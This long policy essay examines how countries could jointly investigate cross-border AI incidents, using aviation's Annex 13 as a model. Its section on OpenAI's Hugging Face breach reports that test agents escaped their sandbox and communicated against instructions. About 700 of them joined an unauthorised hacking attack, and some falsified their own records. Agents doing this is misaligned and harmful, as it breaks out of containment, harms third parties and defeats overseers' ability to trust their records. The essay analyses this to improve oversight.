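Wong's proposal is a good one for the drug-dosing case because the hospitals in D and E are users, see the harm first, and currently have no way to share their reports with each other. How well it would work depends largely on details Wong left open, such as whether a report must name the product and who would compare reports from different countries. Participants could use the OECD form instead of inventing another, which would also give the form the practical test it has lacked.

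The pilot should also have a measure of success other than the number of reports. Organisers could give the same dozen incident descriptions to officials in each country and see whether they choose the same categories. They could also count how often the exchange reveals a previously unknown link between cases in two countries. If the count were still zero after a year, more reports of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

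### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

A voluntary scheme can start without a treaty or a new law, and can cover near misses that legislators have not managed to define. People may also report more openly if a report can't lead to a fine. The weakness is that few people report. Agarwal and Nene point out that the two databases they studied offer no incentive to do so, and that worries about data privacy may put people off.

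Low reporting especially harms comparisons between countries, because both countries have to report before anyone can see a link. Suppose hospitals report one overdose in ten, and each report is independent of the others. D, with nine cases, has a 61% chance of producing at least one report, and E, with three cases, has a 27% chance. The chance that both do is about 17%. If hospitals reported half of their cases, it would rise to 87%.

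A legal duty should raise those rates, but only for events the law covers, and probably none of the reporting laws described earlier would have covered the Medicare breach. A duty with a very low threshold would produce too many reports. It also makes little sense to punish an ordinary user for failing to report a strange answer from a chatbot.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, all collecting the same core information. That seems right. Developers and organisations that deploy AI in places such as hospitals should have to report harm and unauthorised access, since they have the records and can afford the staff. Individual users, and anyone who sees a near miss, should be able to report voluntarily on a shorter version of the same form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also treats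 mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a government can use both.

Countries would join Singapore's pilot voluntarily, but nothing in the proposal would stop a participating country from requiring its own hospitals and companies to report incidents. Governments might accept this more readily than a treaty, because each would set its own penalties and promise the others only a readable copy of the results.

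## Deciding which country leads

When reports from two countries turn out to describe the same failure, someone has to lead the investigation. In aviation, the country where the aircraft crashed leads, and up to four others have a right to take part. That rule also suits an AI incident with one victim abroad, but when one model harms people in a dozen countries, it puts each of them in the lead.

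### What AI proposals borrow from aviation

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis makes the most direct case for the aviation model, in a 2026 article on the EU AI Act that *Beyond Training* summarises. He proposes independent investigation authorities, which would improve a system in which companies investigate themselves. But if France and Germany each had such an authority and the same AI model failed in both countries, the authorities' independence would not determine which should lead or what part an American investigator could play.

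Other proposals borrow different parts of the aviation system. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which set out the design of the AI Incident Database, adopted the idea of a shared archive of past accidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* compares its proposal with the NTSB's investigations and the rules that the FAA writes after them. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent US agency to investigate AI incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that governments build the technical capacity to investigate causes, as they have in aviation and finance. Investigators would need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

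A single government could adopt any of these ideas on its own. The Future Society goes further in a 2026 report on shared infrastructure for cross-border incidents. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the report, *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), quotes it as calling existing mechanisms inadequate and mentions six pillars for something better. The report recommends a statutory right of access to incident data, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal means of halting AI agents. *Physical AI* calls for compatible procedures between countries but does not specify which country should lead.

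It is hard to find direct discussion of whether the developer's state should be entitled to take part in an investigation, as the state of design is in aviation. The mapping below is therefore inferred from Annex 13 and does not come from any of these papers.

### Aviation's five roles and their AI counterparts

| Aviation role | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
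| State of occurrence | Affected state | It has the victims, the witnesses and the damaged systems, and legal power over all of them | Much of the evidence is abroad, and there may be many affected states |
| State of design | Developer's state | It has jurisdiction over the people who made the design choices | It may never have examined the model, and other people may have altered it since |
| State of manufacture | Country of the training or hosting site | Training produces the finished model, and a host may keep records of when it ran | Training can use several sites, and hosting continues during the incident and can move |
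| State of the operator | Deployer's state | The deployer chose the task, the instructions and the permissions | The deployer may be the developer, or an anonymous user |
| State of registry | None | – | AI systems have no nationality and no general register |

The affected state closely matches aviation's state of occurrence, except in the evidence it holds. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesia had the wreckage and both flight recorders. After the Medicare breach, Australia had the portal's server logs, but OpenAI had the agent's logs.

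A country that only hosts a model is a poor match for the state of manufacture. Annex 13 defines that state by the company responsible for final assembly, so a developer that trains its model in a rented data centre abroad is, in effect, its own manufacturer. The developer's state would then be the state of both design and manufacture, as the United States was for the 737 MAX. The hosting country is more like the states that join an inquiry because they supply information, and the lead country can limit their role. A narrow role seems right, since a cloud host sees little of what a model does.

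The missing registry matters because aviation falls back on the state of registry when an aircraft crashes on the high seas or the state of occurrence does not act. Draft European Commission guidance offers a partial substitute. According to the law firm Freshfields, it treats the deployer's business location as the place of a serious incident when the exact place is unknown. Under the Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The deployers of the invented drug-dosing assistant are the hospitals, so the rule would point to countries D and E rather than country C, where its developer is based. For an agent like the one in the Medicare breach, where OpenAI was both deployer and developer, the rule would give the inquiry to the developer's state.

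On this mapping, D and E, the countries with the overdosed patients, would each be a state of occurrence and would lead their own inquiries, as Indonesia and Ethiopia did. A, where the developer is based, would have a representative in both inquiries, who would see nine cases in one and three in the other. Annex 13's confidentiality rule would stop the representative from telling E what D had found without D's consent, but A's own regulator could learn of it and act. The right of the developer's state to be represented may therefore be more useful for AI incidents than aviation's rule on who leads, because it connects inquiries that would otherwise be separate.

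### Five ways to choose the lead

No candidate has all four qualities of a good lead country: access to the evidence, the competence to interpret it, no stake in the answer, and enough legitimacy for victims and other governments to accept its findings.

An affected state has the strongest claim to legitimacy, since its government answers to the victims. It can order local hospitals, banks or agencies to hand over records, but it can't order a foreign developer to do so. Affected states also vary in their competence to investigate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of its twenty jurisdictions impose no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Canada, one of the eight, has a body that evaluates AI, so a country can have specialists who never hear of an incident they could help explain. A country without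 specialists could delegate the technical work, as Annex 13 allows. An affected state isn't always neutral. Australian agencies failed to notice the Medicare breach for almost three months, so an honest inquiry would have to examine them too.

If the developer's state leads, its officials can interview the engineers and, so far as its law permits, demand logs and training records. That state is also the most likely to employ people who can interpret those records, and it can run a single inquiry, whereas the affected states might each run their own. But its government may not be independent of the company, because it may use the company's models or regard the company as a national asset, so hospitals abroad would be slow to believe its finding that their own staff were at fault. Since several of the largest developers are American, letting the developer's state lead would also put the United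 States in charge of a large share of the world's serious cases.

Giving the lead to the state with the most harm seems fair and, in principle, identifies a single country. That state would have the most evidence from victims and little reason to protect the developer, though it might have no specialists. But someone has to measure the harm before the investigation starts. In the drug-dosing case, D has nine patients and E three, but if both deaths were in E, many people would say that E had suffered more. The counts also depend on reporting. If D's hospitals report one case in ten and E's report half, officials should expect about one report from D and one or two from E, so E would look worse hit. Large countries would also usually lead simply because they have more users.

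A joint team solves several of these problems at once. Each member brings its own legal powers, specialists from one country can work with witnesses from another, and no single government can suppress an unwelcome finding. Victims in every participating country would be represented. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes cross-border joint investigations among its indicators of how well countries cooperate on AI. But a joint investigation sacrifices speed and clarity, because the team has to agree on who keeps the evidence, whose secrecy laws apply and what happens when members disagree. Ethiopia, France and the United States could not agree about flight 302 even though one of them had the final say, and if all three had needed to sign the report, it might never have been issued.

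The fifth option is to choose case by case. Governments could pick the state with the best access and the right specialists, and pass over one with an obvious conflict of interest. But the inquiry would be legitimate only if its lead was chosen legitimately, and a powerful state could use its influence to lead an inquiry into its own company or to avoid leading one it found awkward. Bargaining also takes time, during which logs expire and developers update their models. Annex 13 limits both problems by naming a default lead and letting it delegate, so work begins on the first day even if the lead later changes.

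### The rules applied to three cases

The Medicare breach had one affected state and one developer's state. In the second case, xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people, harming people in at least 12 jurisdictions. The third case is hypothetical. A company in country F publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone unknown retrains a copy to remove its safeguards and posts it online, and criminals use that copy to defraud pensioners in countries D and E.

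| Rule | Medicare breach | Grok images | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected state | Australia | At least 12 leads | D and E, separately |
| Developer's state | United States | United States | F, which may have few relevant records |
| Most harm | Australia | Unclear | D or E, once someone has counted the victims |
| Joint team | Australia and the United States | A dozen or more members | D, E and F at first, and others as the trail leads to them |
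| Case by case | Probably Australia | One state that the others accept | D or E first, possibly another state later |

The Medicare breach is the easy case because Australia would lead under three of the five rules, and a two-country team would probably do most of its early work there. An inquiry led by the United States might never have started, because no federal law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. The main objection to Australia leading is that its own agencies carried out its rapid review. Annex 13's standard of independence would require a body separate from Services Australia and from the security agencies that missed the intrusion. A US representative could have brought OpenAI's engineers into the inquiry as advisers.

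The response to the Grok images shows what happens when no rule decides which country leads. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* treats the episode as a case study in missing international coordination. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's media regulator demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law, but none of them could act for the others. The Geopolitical Monitor article attributes this to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will.

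A lead investigator would only have to establish how the Grok images came about, what xAI knew and which safeguards were missing. Each government could then apply its own law to the same facts, so the lead investigator would not need the power to ban Grok in other countries. Twelve separate inquiries would ask xAI much the same questions and might get slightly different answers.

Choosing the lead country is hard because even the place of harm is ambiguous. The person in an AI-generated image may live in one country, the user who requested it in another, and most of the people who saw it in a third. A rule that the country with the most harm leads would pick a different country depending on which of these counts as the place of harm. A team drawn from every affected government would be too big to work quickly. The affected states would do better to choose one of themselves to lead, with two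 or three others supplying staff and the rest receiving drafts. The developer's state should take part, but there is good reason not to let it lead, because the investigation is mainly about its own company's conduct.

Someone would also have to call the affected states together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that every reporting duty it examined requires a single organisation to report on matters within its own control. When the same failure appears in several models, or several products harm the same group of people, no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for examining the problem as a whole.

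In the open-weight case, the developer's state is a much weaker candidate to lead than usual. The company in F can explain how its original model behaved, but it has no logs from copies on other people's machines, and it did not make the change that mattered. The deployer's state can't lead instead, because nobody knows who the deployer is. D and E are the only states investigators can identify on the first day, so one of them has to start the investigation.

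Because the weights are open, specialists in D can download the original model and study it without asking F for anything. If they also recover the altered copy, they can compare the two. They can't easily get the record of who ran the altered copy. *Beyond Training* points out that retraining can remove the safeguards inside a model but not the controls on an outside platform, and that the operator of a commercial platform can see every request that passes through it. If the criminals rented such a platform in country G, the useful records are in G, and D might reasonably hand part of the inquiry over to G. If they used their own computers, there may be no records to find. In either case, the police will probably lead the search for the culprits, so the safety investigators can focus on whether the original safeguards were too easy to remove.

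The cases suggest that the affected state should lead by default but be free to delegate. If several states are affected, they should have perhaps ten days to choose one of themselves to lead, and each should secure its own evidence in the meantime. If they can't agree, a rota that the governments had agreed beforehand could settle it. Picking the state that was notified first would be quick, but it would let a developer choose its investigator by choosing whom to tell first. In every case, the developer's state should have the same right to take part that Annex 13 gives the state of design, which includes seeing the draft report and commenting on it, but not vetoing it.

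### Objections to the aviation model

Some harm has no clear location. The ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania live in many countries, and no single event can be called the accident. For a single patient, the harm is where the patient lives, even if the server is elsewhere. That gives investigators a place to begin, but doesn't tell them whether the chatbot made the patient worse. When an effect is spread across a large population, location can't settle which country should lead. Governments would learn more about such an effect from a long-term medical study than from an inquiry into a selected case, and a study doesn't need a lead state in Annex 13's sense.

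The number of incidents is another worry. Airliner accidents are rare enough for specialists to spend a year or more on each, while a faulty model can fail thousands of times in an afternoon. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found formal investigations in 357 recorded AI incidents, about a third of those it examined. Government bodies led 220 of the investigations and AI companies led 72. Governments therefore already open many inquiries, but these incidents were mostly prominent enough for someone to record them, and the count doesn't measure how thorough the inquiries were.

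Investigators should study a shared cause once. If a single update produced all twelve overdoses, one investigation could explain them by examining two or three patients closely and checking the rest against the result. *Beyond Training* suggests drug safety as a model. Drug regulators collect many reports, most of them minor, and look for the few severe patterns that need a quick response. Aviation's rules also leave the lead country free to decide how far each inquiry should go. Combining the two seems workable, with a method like drug safety's to find the pattern and one like aviation's to explain it.

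*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* raised a related problem in 2020. Air accidents share a well-defined setting, but people can use AI in any setting. Experience with past crashes helps an investigator a lot with the next one, but experience with a hospital's dosing assistant may not help much with a bank's lending model. No AI agency could employ experts in every field, but it could keep a permanent staff who understand models and borrow the rest of each team from the relevant sector, such as from a medicines regulator for the overdoses. The need for sector expertise is another reason to let the affected state lead, since its officials know how its hospitals work.

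A developer can change or withdraw a model overnight, whereas aircraft wreckage stays much as it was. By the time D and E have settled who leads, the version that gave the wrong doses may be gone. Under the EU AI Act, as Freshfields explains, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule applies to high-risk systems in the EU and restricts the provider only until it gives notice. A lead state elsewhere would have to ask the developer on its first day to preserve the old version. Unlike wreckage, software can be copied exactly, so the developer can store the old version and repair the live one without making patients wait for the investigators to finish.

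The hardest objection is that no treaty binds the developer's state. If Australia named itself lead investigator, the United States would have no obligation to cooperate. *Beyond Training* adds that national rules can't reach a foreign company that sells nothing in the country. Even a strong legal system may give its experts little power. *The Law of Stop* notes that the EU's scientific panel on general-purpose models can raise concerns but can't compel access on its own or require anyone to act on its findings.

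*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that organisations can adopt protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. Its case studies suggest that countries respond best to a crisis through institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. A protocol could settle in advance matters such as whom to call, which country leads by default and what a representative may see, but it could not make an unwilling government produce a company's logs.

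An agreement on AI investigations might also need fewer signatories than Annex 13 did. An airliner can crash almost anywhere, so aviation needed nearly every country to take part. The developers of the most capable models are in far fewer countries, and an affected state mainly needs commitments from those countries. If Australia had a short agreement with the United States on evidence and representatives, it would have most of what it lacked in the Medicare case. The weakness is that, without the United States, agreements with a hundred other countries would not have helped Australia.

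## Getting evidence from a developer abroad

An affected state can lead an investigation and still lack most of the evidence, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. An investigator in this position would need at least the items below. The times are approximate because they depend mostly on each company's settings.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Usual holder | How soon it may be lost |
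|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs, including the model's written reasoning | What the agent did, in what order, and its stated reasons | Developer or deployer | Days to months |
| Prompts and instructions | Whether anyone asked for the harmful action | Developer, deployer or user | At the next product update |
| The exact model version | Which model to examine | Developer | Overnight, if the developer replaces it |
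| Training and evaluation records | Whether the behaviour had appeared before, and who knew | Developer | Months or years |
| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it | Deployer and cloud host | At the first repair |
| Staff interviews | Why people made the decisions they did | Developer and deployer | Weeks, as memories fade and lawyers get involved |
| A way to rerun the model | Whether the failure recurs, and under what conditions | Developer | When the developer shuts down the model or the test environment |
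| Server logs from the damaged system | What the agent did at the receiving end | Affected organisation | Weeks to months |

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an experimental research agent would normally fall outside that rule. GovAI recommends that laws specify what developers must preserve. Until they do, an investigator should ask every holder on the first day to stop deleting records, and settle who may see them later.

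Repairs can also destroy evidence. Engineers who discover an intrusion are right to want to wipe machines and change permissions quickly, but they should copy each system first.

### OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris.

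Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to examine the agents' activity. On 20 July the two companies compared records and found that OpenAI's files contained some credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the intrusion. The victim and the developer had each held part of the evidence for several days, and they connected it within a day of comparing records.

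OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July and promised a technical report, with oversight from a safety committee. The 37-page report came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In it, OpenAI openly describes the warnings it missed, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, so OpenAI paused its cyber tests and made some repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

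The report is weaker at explaining why people made these choices. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes it for quoting almost no reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. A safety investigator would want to ask the staff on call on 27 June what they had seen and what they thought it meant.

OpenAI's handling of the evidence was mixed. Its staff preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside platform before removing them from public view, but they also wiped compromised machines. By 25 July they had stopped all use of the research model and were moving its saved versions into restricted storage, so the model still exists but outsiders can't easily test it. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, partly to assist its lawyers. In the United States, work done for lawyers may be legally privileged, so a foreign investigator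 might never see some of it.

### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI also invited in METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's, four weeks after OpenAI and METR agreed terms.

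Under those terms, METR would answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the terms and say whether important redactions remained unexplained. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

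Other investigators can learn most from how METR checked whether it had all the evidence. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It also had the messages the agents had sent one another, so it picked some at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Most were missing, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selected transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which METR already had. When METR repeated the test, it traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the enlarged set.

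The fuller set changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. The falsification affected about 7% of the transcripts and looked like small experiments. A government investigator could run a similar check starting from the victim's records. Australia, for example, could pick random entries from the Medicare portal's server logs and ask OpenAI to find the matching agent actions.

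METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents' test tasks were impossible, which led them to look for ways to cheat. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive, although METR's work informed OpenAI's report. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tests. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the tests were scored. A developer that accepted OpenAI's account might try to prevent a recurrence by hiding the answers better, which would do little good if METR is right.

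METR's evidence still had gaps. METR could not test whether the behaviour would recur because it could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. METR also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage the day before. A second investigator should ask whether that storage still contains the messages.

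The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had misled it. A government team would do better to use an unrelated model, running on an offline machine so that the developer's records don't reach a competitor.

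The agreement excluded several matters that a full safety investigation would cover, including how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's response and planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The proposal covered how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's terms excluded both questions. One reader of the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

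METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment in drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

### The EU AI Office's inquiry

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the European Commission was already talking to both companies. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. At that point the Commission's AI Office could only ask for help. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that on 2 August the office gained the power to compel cooperation.

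The AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through its ordinary interface or to its source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

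According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in general on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most powerful models. Requests about the summer's breaches followed in October, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

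Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No formal proceedings had opened as of 6 December, nearly five months after the breach, but Bloomberg's sources expect them to open in December or January.

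The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research and these incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* supports that reading, since it lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The case may be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, than for the research model.

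| | OpenAI's review | METR's investigation | AI Office's inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None, though it used outside advisers | Outsiders without a fee, on terms agreed with OpenAI | A public authority with no stake in the company |
| Compulsion | Full control over its own staff and systems | None | Power to demand information and model access, backed by fines |
| Evidence so far | Potentially everything | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Voluntary disclosures and written replies |
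| Publication | 37 pages, after 36 days | 91 pages, after 28 days, with redactions | No findings yet |

The publication times run from OpenAI's announcement and from METR's agreement with the company.

The AI Office's inquiry has the strongest legal powers but has so far published the least, partly because it started later and must build a case that would survive in court. Its purpose also differs, since it is asking whether two companies broke the law, whereas METR wanted to know why the agents acted as they did. No inquiry yet combines METR's technical depth with the AI Office's power to demand evidence. The AI Office has the staff to attempt this, with more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

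### Legal routes to foreign evidence

Most other governments have nothing like Articles 91 and 92. Australia or Kenya would have to choose among the remaining routes in this table.

| Route | Does it need a suspected crime? | Would it serve a safety investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's powers | No | Partly, when the question is also one of compliance or wider risk |
| Mutual legal assistance | Yes | Rarely |
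| Orders under a US CLOUD Act agreement | Yes, a serious one | No |
| Application to a US court | No | Doubtful |
| Direct request to the company | No | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Voluntary agreement made in advance | No | Yes, within its terms |

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional way to get evidence from another country for a criminal case. Police in the affected state send a request through their justice ministry to its counterpart abroad. In the United States, Justice Department lawyers review the request and, if necessary, ask a court to order the company to hand over its records. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that the process took about ten months on average. Mutual legal assistance treaties often restrict the use of the evidence to the purpose stated in the request. If Australian police obtained OpenAI's logs for their inquiry into possible charges, a safety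 investigator might need US consent to read them.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days, so that evidence isn't lost while the requesting member prepares a full request. Australia and the United States are both members, but this route, too, is meant for criminal cases.

Since January 2024, Australian authorities have been able to send orders for electronic data directly to US companies under an agreement based on the US CLOUD Act. The suspected crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Australia may not use the orders to target US companies or people in the United States, which limits the agreement's usefulness in AI incidents. Australian police could ask for a Melbourne fraudster's conversations with a chatbot, but not for the records of a US developer under investigation.

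US courts can also order a company to provide evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal, even if the proceeding doesn't involve a crime. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a European Commission competition case, which would end in a decision that courts could review, could qualify. A safety investigation that ends in recommendations probably wouldn't.

The remaining option is to ask the developer to hand over evidence voluntarily. A direct request is easy to make and can work within hours, and OpenAI offered Australia a briefing in its first email about the Medicare breach. Developers have some reason to agree because they need customers and fear a worse law. But the developer still decides what to hand over, and even a cooperative developer's selection can be incomplete, as METR's first 285 transcripts show.

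An agreement made before an incident would be better, provided it covers the right evidence. Before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had made no similar offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Agence Europe notes that Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Such access lets officials test what a model can do, but it wouldn't show them what an agent did during a particular incident. The agreement should also cover logs, permissions and interviews, specify how long the company will keep each record, and require it to preserve a working copy of the model.

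The EU's powers could help other countries too. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that adequately protects it. Australia could negotiate one, and the AI Office might then share information that Australia couldn't compel OpenAI to provide.

### What data protection authorities have done together

Data protection authorities have jointly investigated foreign technology companies for years, without needing to suspect a crime. Their experience suggests that authorities can share the work fairly easily but have difficulty enforcing the result.

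In July 2020 the British and Australian authorities opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, a US company that had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a facial recognition service. They already had a memorandum of understanding and belonged to a wider arrangement for cross-border cases. Each reached its own decision under its own law. Australia ruled against Clearview in October 2021 and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held. Britain fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data.

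Clearview appealed in both countries. A British tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction over a company serving foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal largely disagreed two years later and sent the case back. In Australia, Clearview dropped its appeal, so the order stood. But in August 2024 Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, decided not to pursue the company further, although there was no public proof that it had deleted the images. France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview tens of millions of euros but have struggled to collect, because the company has no office or assets in the EU.

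When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so no single data protection authority could take the lead and each could open its own case. Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023. Two weeks later the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force. Its members exchanged information and wrote a common questionnaire so that OpenAI wouldn't get different questions from each country. The task force had no power to decide a case. It published preliminary views in May 2024, 13 months after it began. By then OpenAI had an Irish office, and Ireland's authority could lead on continuing matters.

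Italy got results much faster by acting alone. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes to satisfy the regulator and restored the service within a month. This worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers, whereas Clearview had little to lose in Britain or Australia. Italy did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the €15 million fine in court.

An AI safety investigation could adopt the common questionnaire and the separate national decisions. It also wouldn't need to collect a fine, which was the hardest part of these cases. But the authorities could learn a good deal about Clearview from its public statements and products, whereas investigators of an AI agent may not have enough evidence to begin without the developer's logs.

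### Trade secrets, personal data and national security

Developers have real secrets to protect, such as how they train models and how much computing power they use. METR's visits show one workable compromise. Its investigators read the unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices and wrote a private report with more than 100 verbatim passages of model reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these passages in the public version and made METR paraphrase others.

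Investigators who work on site can't check a doubtful detail once they have gone home. METR had this problem with at least one event in its chronology. If the AI safety institute in the developer's state kept a sealed copy of the evidence, investigators could return to it, and nobody could alter the originals unnoticed. The company should be able to propose redactions, but someone with no stake in the findings should decide which to allow.

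Personal data is a smaller obstacle when an agent was doing a developer's own research, because its logs may contain little about customers. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach had no impact on its customer data. Personal data would be a much bigger obstacle in the invented drug-dosing case, because the logs would contain patients' names and prescriptions. The hospitals in D and E could replace names with codes before sharing the files and keep the list that matches codes to names. Investigators in A could then compare all twelve overdoses without knowing who the patients were. Removing names may not be enough to protect people who confide in chatbots, because their conversations can identify them. Investigators should read these conversations on site and take away only their notes.

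National security is the most difficult ground for withholding evidence because outsiders can't easily judge whether the concern is genuine. Records of a break-in may describe unrepaired weaknesses, and a model that can find new ones is itself sensitive. The obvious solution is for experts with security clearance to examine the restricted material and give the wider team a written answer to a specific question, such as whether the agent had acted outside its instructions. Britain, Australia and the United States already share secret intelligence, so each could nominate a few such experts in advance.

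Countries outside such alliances could instead write the tests they want run on the model and let the developer run them while a neutral expert watches, perhaps one from a third country that both governments trust. Ethiopia similarly turned to a third country when it sent its flight recorders to Paris. The expert could confirm that the developer had used the right model and reported every result, and the model and its secrets could stay on the developer's premises.

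## When a country refuses or has a stake in the findings

A neutral expert can watch a test only if the developer and its government agree to run it. In aviation, a treaty obliges states to investigate accidents, but one government has still withheld a final report for years, and another has investigated a disaster that its own forces caused.

### Three air disasters

China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 dived into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and the airline is mostly state-owned. The Civil Aviation Administration of China, which regulates the country's airlines, ran the investigation. The United States took part as the state of design, and the NTSB helped recover data from the recorders. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to US officials, the data suggested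 that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive.

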